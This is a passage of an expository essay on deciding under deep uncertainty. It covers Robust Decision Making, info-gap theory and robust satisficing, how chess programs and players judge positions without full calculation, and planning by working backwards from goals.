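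### Testing a strategy against many futures

Under deep uncertainty, probabilities can be unknown, and people may also disagree about what causes what or what would count as success, as Popper (2022) explains in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*. A fixed goal settles what counts as success, but unknown probabilities and disagreement about causes are enough to make a single forecast unreliable. Around 2000, researchers at RAND, an American public policy research organisation, developed a method called Robust Decision Making for such problems.

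*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that runs the analysis backwards. It starts with a strategy, whereas the usual approach is to predict the future and then find the best plan for it. The decision-makers propose a strategy, often the one they already have, and say what it has to achieve. Analysts run it through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, and search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure. The decision-makers revise the strategy to deal with those conditions, and the analysts test it again. They repeat this until the decision-makers are willing to accept the remaining weaknesses.

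RAND used the method to study which air-launched weapons the US military should stock when it doesn't know what wars it will fight. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) put a fast model that assigns weapons to targets inside a program that generates possible series of military campaigns, and explored many thousands of these twenty-year series. They began with a broad range of stockpiles, moved on to some that seemed more robust, and then looked for the conditions in which those did badly. They tested one strategy, Big+Deter-Mixed, separately in a moderate and an extreme scenario.

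They did find a strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures, but it depended on the rules for replacing weapons after each campaign as well as on the choice of weapons. Suppose two air forces start with identical stocks and use up most of their short-range bombs in a first war. If one restores every type to its original level and the other buys whatever suits the enemy it now expects to face, they will enter the second war with different stocks and may do very differently in it. So nobody can tell how good the original stockpile was without knowing the policy for refilling it.

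The munitions study was a proof of concept, and all its wars were simulated. Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019) later recommended in *Air Force Capability Development Planning* that the US Air Force use Robust Decision Making to plan its future capabilities. They also work for RAND, so their recommendation is not independent evidence that the method works.

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, adopted a 25-year plan to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change. Lempert, Popper and colleagues tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its original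 best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 cases.

The analysts traced the failures to three conditions occurring together: a drop of at least 10% in rainfall, a drop of at least 3% in the rain that sinks into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. They then tested a version of the plan with the same near-term actions, in which the agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too large. That version failed in only about 30 cases. The agency finally chose to also add more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25.

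Most of the improvement came from replacing a fixed plan with a policy. Checking and correcting removed about 90 of the failures, and the additional early investment removed about five more. Early investment can still be useful. With every early improvement on the list, the original plan would have avoided almost all the failures without later corrections, but it would have been harder to carry out. Corrections also work only if the agency can still afford them and has somewhere to get the water when they are needed.

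Popper notes that analysts often spread their cases evenly across the range of each uncertain factor. A count of failures then measures how much of that range is dangerous, not how likely the dangerous part is, so it shouldn't be read as a probability. If very dry decades are rare, the 2005 plan's chance of failing was much lower than 120 in 200. The count would also have been different if the analysts had considered a wider range of rainfall, so the choice of futures matters here as it did for the hospital.

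Analysts can partly guard against this by looking for futures they missed. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two. There were far too many possible combinations of assumptions to test, so a search program picked 1,611 to represent them. The researchers then varied only the five factors that mattered most to the decision. The last step in such a study is to search the full range of combinations for counterexamples. This can find a bad combination missing from the sample, but not a factor that nobody put in the model.

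The method is most persuasive when it shows that a conclusion depends on one doubtful assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know whether renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts varied 17 quantities and found that two affected the answer most: how likely a very large attack was, and how much a future Congress would pay to property owners without insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and so concluded that the guarantee would be expensive. Under almost any other assumption about those payments, the guarantee saved taxpayers money. The hospital officials could use the same approach, because they only have to agree on whether the probability that their budget will grow is above or below 71%.

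Robust Decision Making usually compares strategies by regret, the difference between what a strategy achieves in some future and what the best strategy for that future would have achieved. Popper gives an example with four strategies. One does well if difficult conditions are unlikely, and another if they are likely. A third is rarely the best but is second best at most odds, and he suggests it as a hedge for people who can't estimate how likely the difficult conditions are. An analyst looking only for the best strategy would probably have discarded it. But regret is relative, so a strategy with no regret can still have a bad result, as Popper acknowledges. For example, if a storm closes the airport, a traveller's choice of bus carries no regret because no other bus would have let her catch her flight.

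### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong your estimates can be before you might fail to get what you need. Suppose a traveller expects the bus to take 40 minutes and the train 50, and that for each unit of error in her estimates the bus could take up to 40 minutes longer and the train up to 10. If she has an hour, the bus is sure to be in time only if the error is at most half a unit, while the train is sure to be in time with an error of up to a full unit, so she should take the train. If she has only 45 minutes, the train would be late even if her estimates were perfect, so she should take the bus. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim contrasts this with planning for the worst case, which requires knowing how bad the worst case is. He argues that the more robust choice is often, but not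 always, more likely to succeed. In the example it is more likely to succeed if errors of any given number of units are equally likely for the bus and the train. Moshe Sniedovich objected that the method tests robustness only around an estimate that may be badly wrong. Ben-Haim replies that when a decision can tolerate very large errors, we can be confident in it far from the estimate too. That is fair, but the analyst must judge what counts as a large error, and under deep uncertainty she may have little basis for that judgment.

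### Is it rational to aim for good enough in most cases?

Advocates of Robust Decision Making and info-gap theory recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough over as wide a range of possibilities as you can. Mogensen and Thorstad assess this rule as a principle of rational choice. In the version they favour, an agent sets a fixed threshold for what is good enough and considers every probability distribution that her evidence allows. She chooses the option whose expected utility reaches the threshold on the largest share of those distributions. For an agent with a single goal, an option's expected utility is just the probability that she reaches the goal if she chooses that option.

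Suppose a student is choosing between two courses, and five forecasts of the job market all fit the evidence. A specialised course gives her a 95% chance of a job on three of the forecasts and 70% on the other two. A general course gives her 82% on all five. If a chance of at least 80% is good enough, the general course is good enough on all five forecasts and the specialised course on three, so robust satisficing favours the general course. If she instead gives the forecasts equal weight and maximises her chance of a job, she should specialise, because her average chance is then 85%.

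The main argument against maximising expected value in such cases is that it can rely too heavily on a guess. The philosopher John Broome advises policymakers facing climate change to estimate the probabilities as best they can and then maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad find a recurring worry in the work on Robust Decision Making that a policy that is best on someone's best guess could be disastrous on other distributions that the evidence doesn't exclude. A student who took one of the optimistic forecasts as her best guess would believe she had a 95% chance of a job, and wouldn't notice that two equally credible forecasts put it at 70%.

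Other rules for uncertain probabilities have a similar fault. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the distributions to members of a committee. Under robust satisficing, every member gets a vote. If we instead rank options by their lowest expected utility, only the most pessimistic member's view counts. If we permit any option that is best on at least one distribution, a single member can approve what all the others would reject.

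It also lets each member vote for more than one option, which Mogensen and Thorstad think is the best reason for aiming for a good enough option instead of the best one. Suppose 60% of the committee prefers combining a carbon tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefers the tax alone. If each member votes only for their favourite, the combined policy wins. But if the combined policy is split into two versions, one with a larger subsidy, and its supporters divide equally between them, the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version, even though it is no more popular than before. If members can vote for every policy they find acceptable, most supporters of one combined version will vote for the other too. This protection against vote splitting matters because people can always divide a policy into more versions, much as the second hospital official merged six arrangements into two.

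This works only if the standard of acceptability stays the same when an option is added. A standard based on regret can change, because a new option can raise the best achievable result and so turn a small regret into a large one. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the usual use of regret in Robust Decision Making and recommend a fixed threshold. They add that an unavoidable disaster is still a disaster. Similarly, when a goal can only be reached or missed, missing it should count as a failure even if no option would have reached it.

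A fixed threshold has its own drawback, however, because it treats near misses and hopeless failures the same. A course that gave the student a 79% chance on every forecast would pass on none, so it would lose to a course that gave her 80% on one forecast and no chance on the other four. Few people who wanted a job would choose the second course. The result in the original example also depends on the threshold, since the specialised course wins at 90% and the two courses tie at 70%. Mogensen and Thorstad allow that robust satisficing might be only one requirement among several, and that other ways of voting, with no threshold, might be better.

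Nobody has yet been able to observe whether people who follow the rule do better in the long run, because the policies in question have effects over decades or centuries. Mogensen and Thorstad know of studies on how decision-makers use and perceive the RAND tools, but those studies don't track long-run results.

The most serious objection is that the rule relies on the probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that an option passes on a larger share of the distributions, we need a way to measure shares. If that measure is a probability, then, as the statistician Leonard Savage argued, we can average the distributions, weighting each by its probability, to get a single distribution. The student got 85% this way, and she could then simply maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the measure is a probability only if exactly one of the distributions is correct. Perhaps none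 is, because the evidence is too vague to justify any precise distribution. They aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct answer.

Someone who counts futures instead of distributions can't give this reply, because exactly one future will happen. In a fully described future, a policy either reaches its goal or doesn't, so choosing the policy that succeeds in the most futures maximises the probability of success if every future is equally likely. On that assumption, the water agency's plan went from about a 40% chance of success to 85% when its failures fell from nearly 120 to about 30. Anyone who finds equal weights arbitrary can use others and see whether the choice of policy changes. If one plan succeeds in every future where its rival does and in some others, no weights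 can make the rival better.

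## Recognising a good position without calculating to the end: chess

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so if both sides played perfectly, each position would be a certain win for White, a certain win for Black or a certain draw. For most positions, though, nobody can work out which, because there are too many continuations to check. Shannon (1950) estimated the number in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly a thousand ways for each side to make one move. A typical game lasts about 40 moves, which gives around 10¹²⁰ possible continuations from the start. A machine that checked a million of them every second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

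Chess gets simpler as pieces leave the board. In 1914 the Spanish inventor Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, however its human opponent played, because simple rules are enough for that ending. A player can therefore aim directly at mate late in the game, but before that she has to settle for moves that leave her well placed.

Even chess masters calculate surprisingly little. The American master Reuben Fine called the idea that they foresee nearly everything "pure fantasy". Shannon describes an experiment in which the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud while choosing a move. One considered 16 continuations and 44 positions, and never looked more than about five moves ahead.

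### Searching a few moves, then judging

Shannon proposed that a computer do much the same: search a few moves ahead and then give each position it reaches a score. His example of a formula for scoring a position P can be written as

f(P) = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m + …

Each small letter on the right stands for White's number of something minus Black's. K, q, r, b, n and p are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, while d, s and i are for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all hard to defend. The letter m is for mobility, the number of legal moves. The king gets 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else. The dots stand for further terms, such as control of the centre. If White is a pawn ahead but the extra pawn is isolated, and Black has eight more legal moves, the score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so Black is slightly better off.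 Shannon described the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates.

The machine chooses White's move on the assumption that Black will answer any move with the reply that gives White the lowest score. It plays the move for which that lowest score is highest. In Shannon's example White has three moves, whose lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. The value of a position is calculated backward in the same way, except that the calculation starts from known results instead of estimates.

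The search finds immediate gains, such as a knight that Black can take next move. Shannon wanted the score to cover advantages that last longer than the machine can look ahead, such as an opposing pawn that will be weak for the next thirty moves. The score is meaningless in the middle of an exchange. When White takes Black's queen, the formula puts White nine points ahead, even though Black is about to take White's queen in return. Shannon therefore wanted the machine to keep searching until the position was quiet.

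In *Fragility of Chess positions*, Barthelemy (2024) tried to measure how far a position is from being quiet. He links each piece to those it attacks or defends, and gives a piece a high score if many of the shortest chains of links between other pieces run through it. A position's fragility is the total score of the pieces under attack. In 20,685 games, nearly all by leading players, fragility typically peaked around move 16. A chess program usually rated the players about level before the peak and further apart after it, and Barthelemy concludes that the peak is often a turning point. That is plausible, but one player tends to pull ahead as a game goes on anyway, so the result would be more convincing if he had also compared the ratings before and after randomly chosen moves.

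Unlike the exact result, Shannon's score is also a matter of degree, because being a queen ahead makes winning easy and being a pawn ahead may not. The exact result can only be a win, a draw or a loss, and two perfect players would know which as soon as they saw the board. The score is therefore closer to an estimate of how likely a fallible player is to win.

### Why the centre is useful

The simplest argument for controlling the centre is a count of the squares a piece can reach from there on an empty board.

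| Piece | From a corner | From a central square |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2 | 8 |
| Bishop | 7 | 13 |
| Rook | 14 | 14 |
| Queen | 21 | 27 |

The figures for the central squares are the maximum for each piece, as Costalba (2013) notes in *Remove unreachable values in mobility table*, a change to the code of the chess program Stockfish. A knight in the centre can also reach any square within four moves, while a knight in one corner needs six to reach the opposite corner. A player who doesn't yet know where the fighting will be can send a central knight to either side of the board.

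Pawns in the centre help the pieces behind them. White has 20 legal moves at the start of the game. If White advances the king's pawn two squares and Black's reply doesn't interfere, White will have 30 on the next turn, because the pawn has made way for the queen and a bishop. Advancing the queen's pawn two squares gives 28. Moving the pawn in front of the left-hand rook one square gives only 19.

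But counting moves can mislead. A king has three moves in a corner and eight in the centre, yet for most of the game players keep it near a corner, where it is harder to attack. A queen in the centre has many moves, but the opponent can gain time by attacking it with less valuable pieces. To allow for this, some programs count only the squares where a piece would be safe from capture, and many give more weight in the opening to knight and bishop moves than to rook moves, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mobility*.

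### Slater's count of legal moves

Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, tested whether players with greater mobility, meaning more legal moves, win more often. The test used master games from tournaments and two matches played between 1914 and the 1930s. Material is little help in judging most positions at move 20, because a player had gained any by then in only 98 of 350 games. Slater therefore took 380 games in which neither side had gained material by move 20, and compared the players' mobility at that point with the final result.

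He counted a White win as +1, a draw as 0 and a Black win as −1. The value of a type of position, f(P), is then the average result of the games that reached it. When he plotted this against White's advantage in mobility, M, the points lay close to a straight line:

f(P) = 0.086 + 1.658M

The online reprint of Slater's paper gives M as a plain difference between the two sides' moves. That must be a misprint, because Slater also says that M has limits of +1 and −1, and one player can easily have ten more moves than the other. The natural definition with those limits is the difference divided by the total:

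M = (White's moves − Black's moves) / (White's moves + Black's moves)

If White has 33 legal moves and Black has 27, then M is 6/60, or 0.1, and f(P) is about 0.25. In a hundred such games, White would win about 25 more than Black. Slater found that White scored 0.27 when a pawn ahead at move 20, so six extra legal moves look almost as good as an extra pawn.

That comparison overstates the value of mobility, because White scores 0.086 even when mobility is equal, presumably from having moved first. If Black has the 33 moves instead, f(P) is −0.08, whereas Black's extra pawn brought it to −0.21. Averaged over the two colours, six extra moves are worth about 0.17 and a pawn about 0.24, so the moves are worth roughly 70% of a pawn. They would be worth 60% by Shannon's guess of a tenth of a pawn per move. The line can't hold for very large advantages, since it gives an average result better than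 a certain win once M passes 0.55.

Slater then asked how well M predicts the result of a single game. Guessing at random gave an error of 89 per hundred games. Ranking the games by M cut this to 63, and adding material to M cut it to 55. These figures seem to be points rather than percentages of games, since random guessing would give 89 if mistaking a win for a loss counted as two points and mistaking either for a draw counted as one.

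An error of 55 is still large, but some of it would remain even if we judged every position perfectly, because players sometimes lose games they should have won. Slater estimated from Alekhine's notes on tournament games that such mistakes alone account for about 40 points per hundred. If that figure applies to Slater's games too, predictions from mobility alone are about halfway between guessing and the best possible predictions.

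### A sign of advantage is not always a good target

Slater concluded that a computer might play tolerable chess if, apart from immediate tactics, it tried to have as many more moves than its opponent as possible. MacDonald, Stumpers and Alan Turing responded at the same London symposium in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, as did the statistician I. J. Good. Turing agreed that mobility is a useful measure of who is ahead in normal play, but said it doesn't follow that players should try to maximise it. He compared this to studying the laundry of men in various positions and deciding that the way to get ahead in life is to send many shirts to the wash each week.

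Slater's masters were trying to win, and they usually gained mobility through moves that were also good for other reasons. A player who aims at mobility itself can gain it through moves the masters would have avoided.

Suppose each side has opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares. White can now bring the queen out to the edge of the board, which teachers warn beginners against, or play the usual knight move towards the centre. Counting each side's legal moves as though it were its turn, White has 39 and Black 26 after the queen move, while White has 27 and Black 29 after the knight move. Slater's line gives the queen move about 0.42, which is much better than being a pawn ahead, and the knight move only 0.03. But Black can defend the attacked pawn with a knight and then drive the queen away with another useful move, and White's extra mobility soon disappears. A program that used Slater's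 statistics as its only guide could therefore play very badly, though this doesn't show that the statistics were wrong, because he fitted the line to positions at move 20, not move 2.

Slater also argued that mobility is fundamental because checkmate reduces the opponent's legal moves to zero. But so does stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check. A program that judged positions only by how few legal moves the opponent had would rate stalemate as highly as checkmate.

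Good objected that mobility doesn't allow enough for tactics, such as forced sequences of captures and checks. He wanted a machine to follow all the forceful lines until they reached quiet positions, and thought mobility might be good enough for judging those positions. Slater accepted this and said the machine should follow forcing lines at least five or six moves deep.

F. L. Stumpers pointed out that Réti, Euwe and Alekhine had shown in the 1920s that mobility and space also bring "a great responsibility". In Alekhine's defence, for example, Black moves a knight around without gaining mobility while White's pawns chase it. White gains space but must then defend the advanced pawns. Slater replied that chess has its fashions and that the modern view might not be final.

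He replied to Turing that an advantage in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of a strategic advantage, so it can't merely be a result of one. But mobility could come first without causing the later advantage, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. A good plan might produce both, giving a player more available moves first and a visible advantage later. A better test would be to have a player choose moves that increase her mobility and see whether she wins more often.

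D. F. Beal and M. C. Smith came close to doing this by accident. They had a program search ahead but gave the final positions random scores. It played better than a program that chose its moves at random, and it improved as it searched further ahead. Levene and Fenner offer an explanation in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*. The program rates each move by the lowest score among the opponent's replies. If one move leaves the opponent 10 replies and another leaves 20, the lowest of all 30 scores is twice as likely to be among the 20, so the program plays the more restrictive move two times out of three. When it searches further ahead, it also tends to pick moves that leave it more choices of its own, because the best of many random scores is usually higher than the best of a few.

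So a program that favoured mobility, though nobody had told it to, played better than random. This is limited evidence that mobility helps a player win, because playing better than random isn't hard. Levene and Fenner also prove only that such a search favours mobility, and they assume that mobility is good for the player.

Later work leaves both Slater and Turing partly right. The Chessprogramming wiki describes one program, OliThink, that scores positions only by material and mobility. *Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental* accepts that mobility, however defined, correlates strongly with winning, but denies that it is fundamental and suggests other definitions that may be more useful. Mobility seems a good way to judge positions at the end of a search, when the tactics have already been dealt with and material counts too, but it is a poor thing to maximise on the next move.

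### What programs learned by playing

Shannon and Slater chose which features to measure because chess players already believed they mattered. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied versions of it saved over a million steps of training. They took six features that human programmers had designed for Stockfish and fitted a formula to predict AlphaZero's evaluations of 100,000 positions from these features.

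Material began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and mobility, threats and king safety from about 32,000. Space came late and never had much weight. After about 25,000 steps, AlphaZero also quickly settled on two favourite first moves, advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. Without a human teacher, it had come to value several things that human players value, including pawns in the centre. But the formula shows only that AlphaZero's judgements correlated with these features, not that it used them to make those judgements.

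Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between the saved versions before he saw these results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and the version at 64,000 beat the one at 32,000 mainly because it evaluated king safety better.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that human players lack. They say human players learn three golden rules for the opening (control the centre, develop the pieces and bring the king to safety), and that these rules can narrow the moves a player considers. AlphaZero puts less weight on material and more on space and active pieces, and switches easily from one side of the board to the other. In one position it planned to advance a pawn near its own king, which seemed to expose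 the king but gained space and opened lines against Black.

Four grandmasters tried to find AlphaZero's moves in a set of positions, studied its answers, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better the second time, by 6 to 42 percentage points. But each idea had only four positions per stage, the positions varied in difficulty, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The gains suggest that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero's play, but they do not show how much.

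The two studies seem to disagree about space, possibly because space and mobility overlap. In Slater's games, a player's control of squares in the opponent's half had a correlation of 0.83 with mobility. When two features are that similar, a formula that already includes one may give the other very little weight, even if a player who ignored both would do badly. The results may also differ because Schut and colleagues picked out unusual positions, whereas McGrath and colleagues averaged over ordinary ones.

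Language models can now search for signs of a good position. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, had eight models write short programs that each test for one feature, or motif, of a position. They kept a motif if it was true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. For example, the player was ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. In more than a third of the winning positions, the player's advantage must have come from something other than material.

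Mobility alone was a weak starting point. One of the two least successful models began with it, while the two most successful improved early on by checking for positional advantages when material was level. One motif, close to the programmers' idea of safe mobility, compared the share of each side's legal moves that would risk losing the piece that moved.

Press and Golubev also asked the models to explain why one move was better than another, and tested whether the explanations held in positions the models hadn't seen. Without the stock of tested motifs, the explanations often relied on coincidences. One explanation was that Black had a pawn on a particular square, which was true in all the good examples but had little to do with who was winning. To catch such mistakes, the researchers included positions from the same line of play in which the stronger side had made one weak move and lost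 its advantage. A motif's score was its accuracy on its worst group of positions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, averaged 3% when asked directly and 30% with the tested motifs.

Even 30% is low. A sign that is reliable across thousands of games can easily miss the one weak move that changes a particular game, so players and programs still need to search. The motifs are still useful. When Press and Golubev built simple scoring formulas from them, the formulas whose motifs were more reliable in new positions also matched Stockfish's choice of the best continuation more often.

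### The same position in different hands

A position's value depends on the best policy available, and a beginner doesn't have a grandmaster's policies available. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models this with the gap between the best move and the second best. The larger the gap, the more likely a player is to find the best move, with the probability

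p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Here Δ is the gap, in hundredths of a pawn, and Δ₀ is the smallest gap the player can reliably notice. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. He multiplies these probabilities over the next eight turns, counting both sides, to get the chance of finding the whole sequence of best moves. The entropy of the sequence goes up by one each time that chance halves.

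Suppose the best move on each of the eight turns is half a pawn better than the second best. A beginner finds the best move 62% of the time and an expert more than 99%, so the beginner has about a 2% chance of finding all eight moves and the expert about 95%. A chess program would give the position the same score for both players.

Barthelemy calculated entropy for about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, about 64% of which were within one pawn of equality. The games were played by top players, so he modelled beginners by changing the parameter Δ₀. Entropy was high for experts mainly in level positions, but for the modelled beginners it was high almost everywhere, even when one side was far ahead.

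Entropy also rises when there are two equally good moves, because the model then gives the player only a 50% chance of choosing the one the program lists first. If there are two equally good moves on every turn, entropy is at its maximum, although the player loses nothing by choosing either. That is an excellent position for someone who wants many ways to reach her goal. Entropy therefore measures how hard it is to follow the program's line, which can be much harder than keeping an advantage.

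Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested the effect of skill more directly. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict what players of a given rating would do next and how often they would win. They then compared two ways of recommending a single move: Stockfish's choice, which assumes perfect play afterwards, and the move after which a player of that rating would win most often. In simulated games, recommending the second move instead of Stockfish's raised the win rate by over 2% for players rated 800 (close to beginners), but by only about 0.3% for those rated 2400 (about as strong as masters).

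Twenty people then played 600 games from positions chosen because the model predicted a difference of at least 20 percentage points between the two recommendations. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move chosen for their level, and the weakest did better by more than 35 points. The strongest players did equally well after either move. The positions were far from typical, so the results don't measure how much such advice would help in an ordinary game, but they show that a weaker player can have a better chance of winning from a position that a perfect player would rate lower.

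Low-rated players in the simulations needed help particularly often when the enemy king was exposed, but stronger players didn't. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that weaker players may not know how to finish the attack. If so, a player learning to attack should also practise the basic checkmates, because until she knows them, an exposed enemy king is worth less to her than the program's score.

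## Working backwards from the goal to find what to secure now

A chess player can learn the signs of a good position from thousands of finished games, but someone who wants to enter a new profession has few examples to learn from, so she has to work out what to secure by thinking about the goal. Levinstein and Rushing argue that an agent seeking goal-robust power needs at least four mental capacities. It must be able to distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be, judge how fragile its plans are, ask what would have to be true for the goal to be achieved, and break those conditions down into further ones.

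### Taking the airport trip apart

Suppose a traveller has to be at the airport by noon. She starts by admitting that she is at home without a ticket. If she confused her wishes with the facts, she would assume the bus she hopes for is coming, and every plan would look sound.

She then works backwards. To catch her flight, she needs her passport and a bus, taxi or train that arrives in time. The bus needs a working engine and a clear road. The taxi needs a free driver, the fare and a clear road, while the train needs an open track. She can go back another step, since a clear road depends on roadworks and the time of day.

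Computer scientists draw this kind of breakdown as an AND/OR tree, which Slagle first used in a program that solved calculus problems. *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems* (Olieslagers, Bnaya and colleagues, 2024) explains that an OR point needs only one of its branches, while an AND point needs all of them. The traveller needs only one of the three vehicles, but she needs the passport whichever she takes, so she should pack it first.

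The tree also makes it easier to judge how fragile a plan is. Suppose the road jams on one trip in ten, the bus breaks down on one in ten, no taxi is free on one in five and the track closes on one in ten, all independently. The bus then works on 81% of trips and the taxi on 72%. If she treated these as independent, she would estimate a 95% chance of arriving by one or the other (1 − 0.19 × 0.28). But a jam stops both, so the true chance is 88% (0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2)). The train alone gives her a 90% chance, and the train with a taxi as fallback gives her 97% (1 − 0.1 × 0.28).

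The order matters too. Levinstein and Rushing would try the train first, because that leaves the taxi available, whereas taking the bus or taxi rules out the train. Like any fallback, the taxi helps only if she learns of the trouble in time, while she is still at the station.

### How far to fill in the plan

Working backwards from a goal could go on forever. Traffic depends on roadworks, roadworks depend on the city's budget, and the budget depends on an election. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) describes how people avoid this by making partial plans, which settle some matters now and leave the rest until later.

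The philosopher Bratman has his own airport example. He intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but hasn't decided how to get from his hotel to the airport. His intention gives him a problem to solve and rules out some solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus afterwards, and he can weigh speed and convenience against cost. He only has to settle the details he believes he must settle by now to carry out the plan. He can ignore the roadworks until Sunday, unless avoiding them means booking something earlier.

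Bratman gives two reasons for settling anything in advance. There may be little time to think when the moment comes, and a person's plans have to fit with each other and with other people's. For example, his wife can't arrange to meet him if she doesn't know when he will land. But settling things in advance also reduces flexibility, and he had to give up the limousine because of his promise to his friend.

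A settled plan also has to be fairly stable. If Bratman reconsidered his flight whenever he learned something new, he would have to rework everything that depended on it. In principle, he should reconsider only when the benefit of changing his mind would outweigh the time and effort of thinking again. People can't work that out every time, so they mostly rely on habit. Bratman considers such a habit reasonable if it can be expected to serve the person's desires well enough in the long run.

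Olieslagers and colleagues looked for backward reasoning in Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars around a board until a red car can leave. They gave 42 people up to 70 puzzles each. About 80% of the players' moves were in the AND/OR tree when they were far from the solution, and about 90% were when they were close, although the tree contained a much smaller share of the possible moves. Players also favoured moves that took only a few steps of reasoning to find. This fits Bratman's view that people stop well before they have broken a plan down completely. But the only alternative model tested was a player who moves at random until the solution is near, and a person thinking forwards might have made many of the same moves.

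### When working backwards saves effort

A maze on paper with many dead ends and one route to the exit is easier to solve from the exit, as *Why people predict backward or forward* points out. *Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction* (2024) reports six experiments by the same researchers, with 1,299 people. Participants learned which emojis tended to follow which, then chose actions that would lead to a rewarded one. They predicted backwards when there were more possible later emojis than earlier ones, and forwards when there were fewer.

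How hard it is to work backwards therefore depends on how many ways lead into the goal, as well as how far off it is. Only a few kinds of vehicle go to the airport, so the traveller can consider them all. A chess player on move one would have to start from an enormous number of possible checkmates, each with many positions that could come before it.

The form of backward prediction used in those experiments saves effort, but it can mislead because it favours common starting points. Suppose 80 of every 100 travellers take the bus and 20 take the train. With the figures above, about 65 arrive on time by bus and 18 by train. Someone who asked the punctual passengers how they travelled would conclude that the bus was the better choice, though the train is more reliable.

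### Does an agent need all four capacities?

Levinstein and Rushing say that seeking goal-robust power requires working backwards from the goal. But an agent that has learned which positions tend to lead to success can move to the best one within reach. AlphaZero comes close to this with its learned judgement of chess positions, though it also searches ahead. Calculating a position's exact value does start from the goal, but it only has to be done once. After that, an agent could look up the best action in a table without knowing why it is best.

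People can also be well placed to reach a goal without reasoning backwards from it. A traveller who always carries taxi money because her mother did is well placed if the bus breaks down, even if she has never asked what her plans depend on. An employee whose firm buys only refundable tickets benefits from someone else's foresight from years ago. Levinstein and Rushing could reply that these people have goal-robust power without seeking it. That is a fair reply, but it makes their claim true largely by definition, because they describe seeking this power as a kind of planning and working backwards as a key part of planning.

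A trained system may also reason backwards without having been designed to. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody had given the network an explicit model of how the game responds to moves. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read from its internal activity which way it would later push a box off each square. The predicted pushes formed paths that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also change the network's moves by altering this activity, so the plans were guiding those moves. This makes learned skill a less convincing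 counterexample than it first appears, but it doesn't show that backward reasoning is necessary, since this was one network playing one game.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) comes closer to proving that something is necessary. It proves that, in almost all cases, an agent that chooses nearly as well as possible after each of a very large set of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Suppose a traveller takes the train whenever she sees a crowd at the bus stop, because crowds usually mean late buses. If a school trip fills the stop one morning, her rule fails. To choose well after every change of this kind, she has to know that late buses cause crowds, not the reverse.

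The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the agent's surroundings in ways that matter to its success. Choosing between a bus and a train for one trip roughly fits, but learning to drive or saving up a taxi fare doesn't, because these are meant to change what the traveller can do next. Knowing what causes what is also different from reasoning backwards from a goal. So the theorem supports the general idea that robust success takes understanding, but it doesn't establish Levinstein and Rushing's list.

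Their claim is most plausible for an agent that faces something new and can't draw on anyone else's experience. The traveller's inherited habit works until taxis stop accepting cash. Then she has to work out what the money was for, or learn it by repeatedly missing flights.

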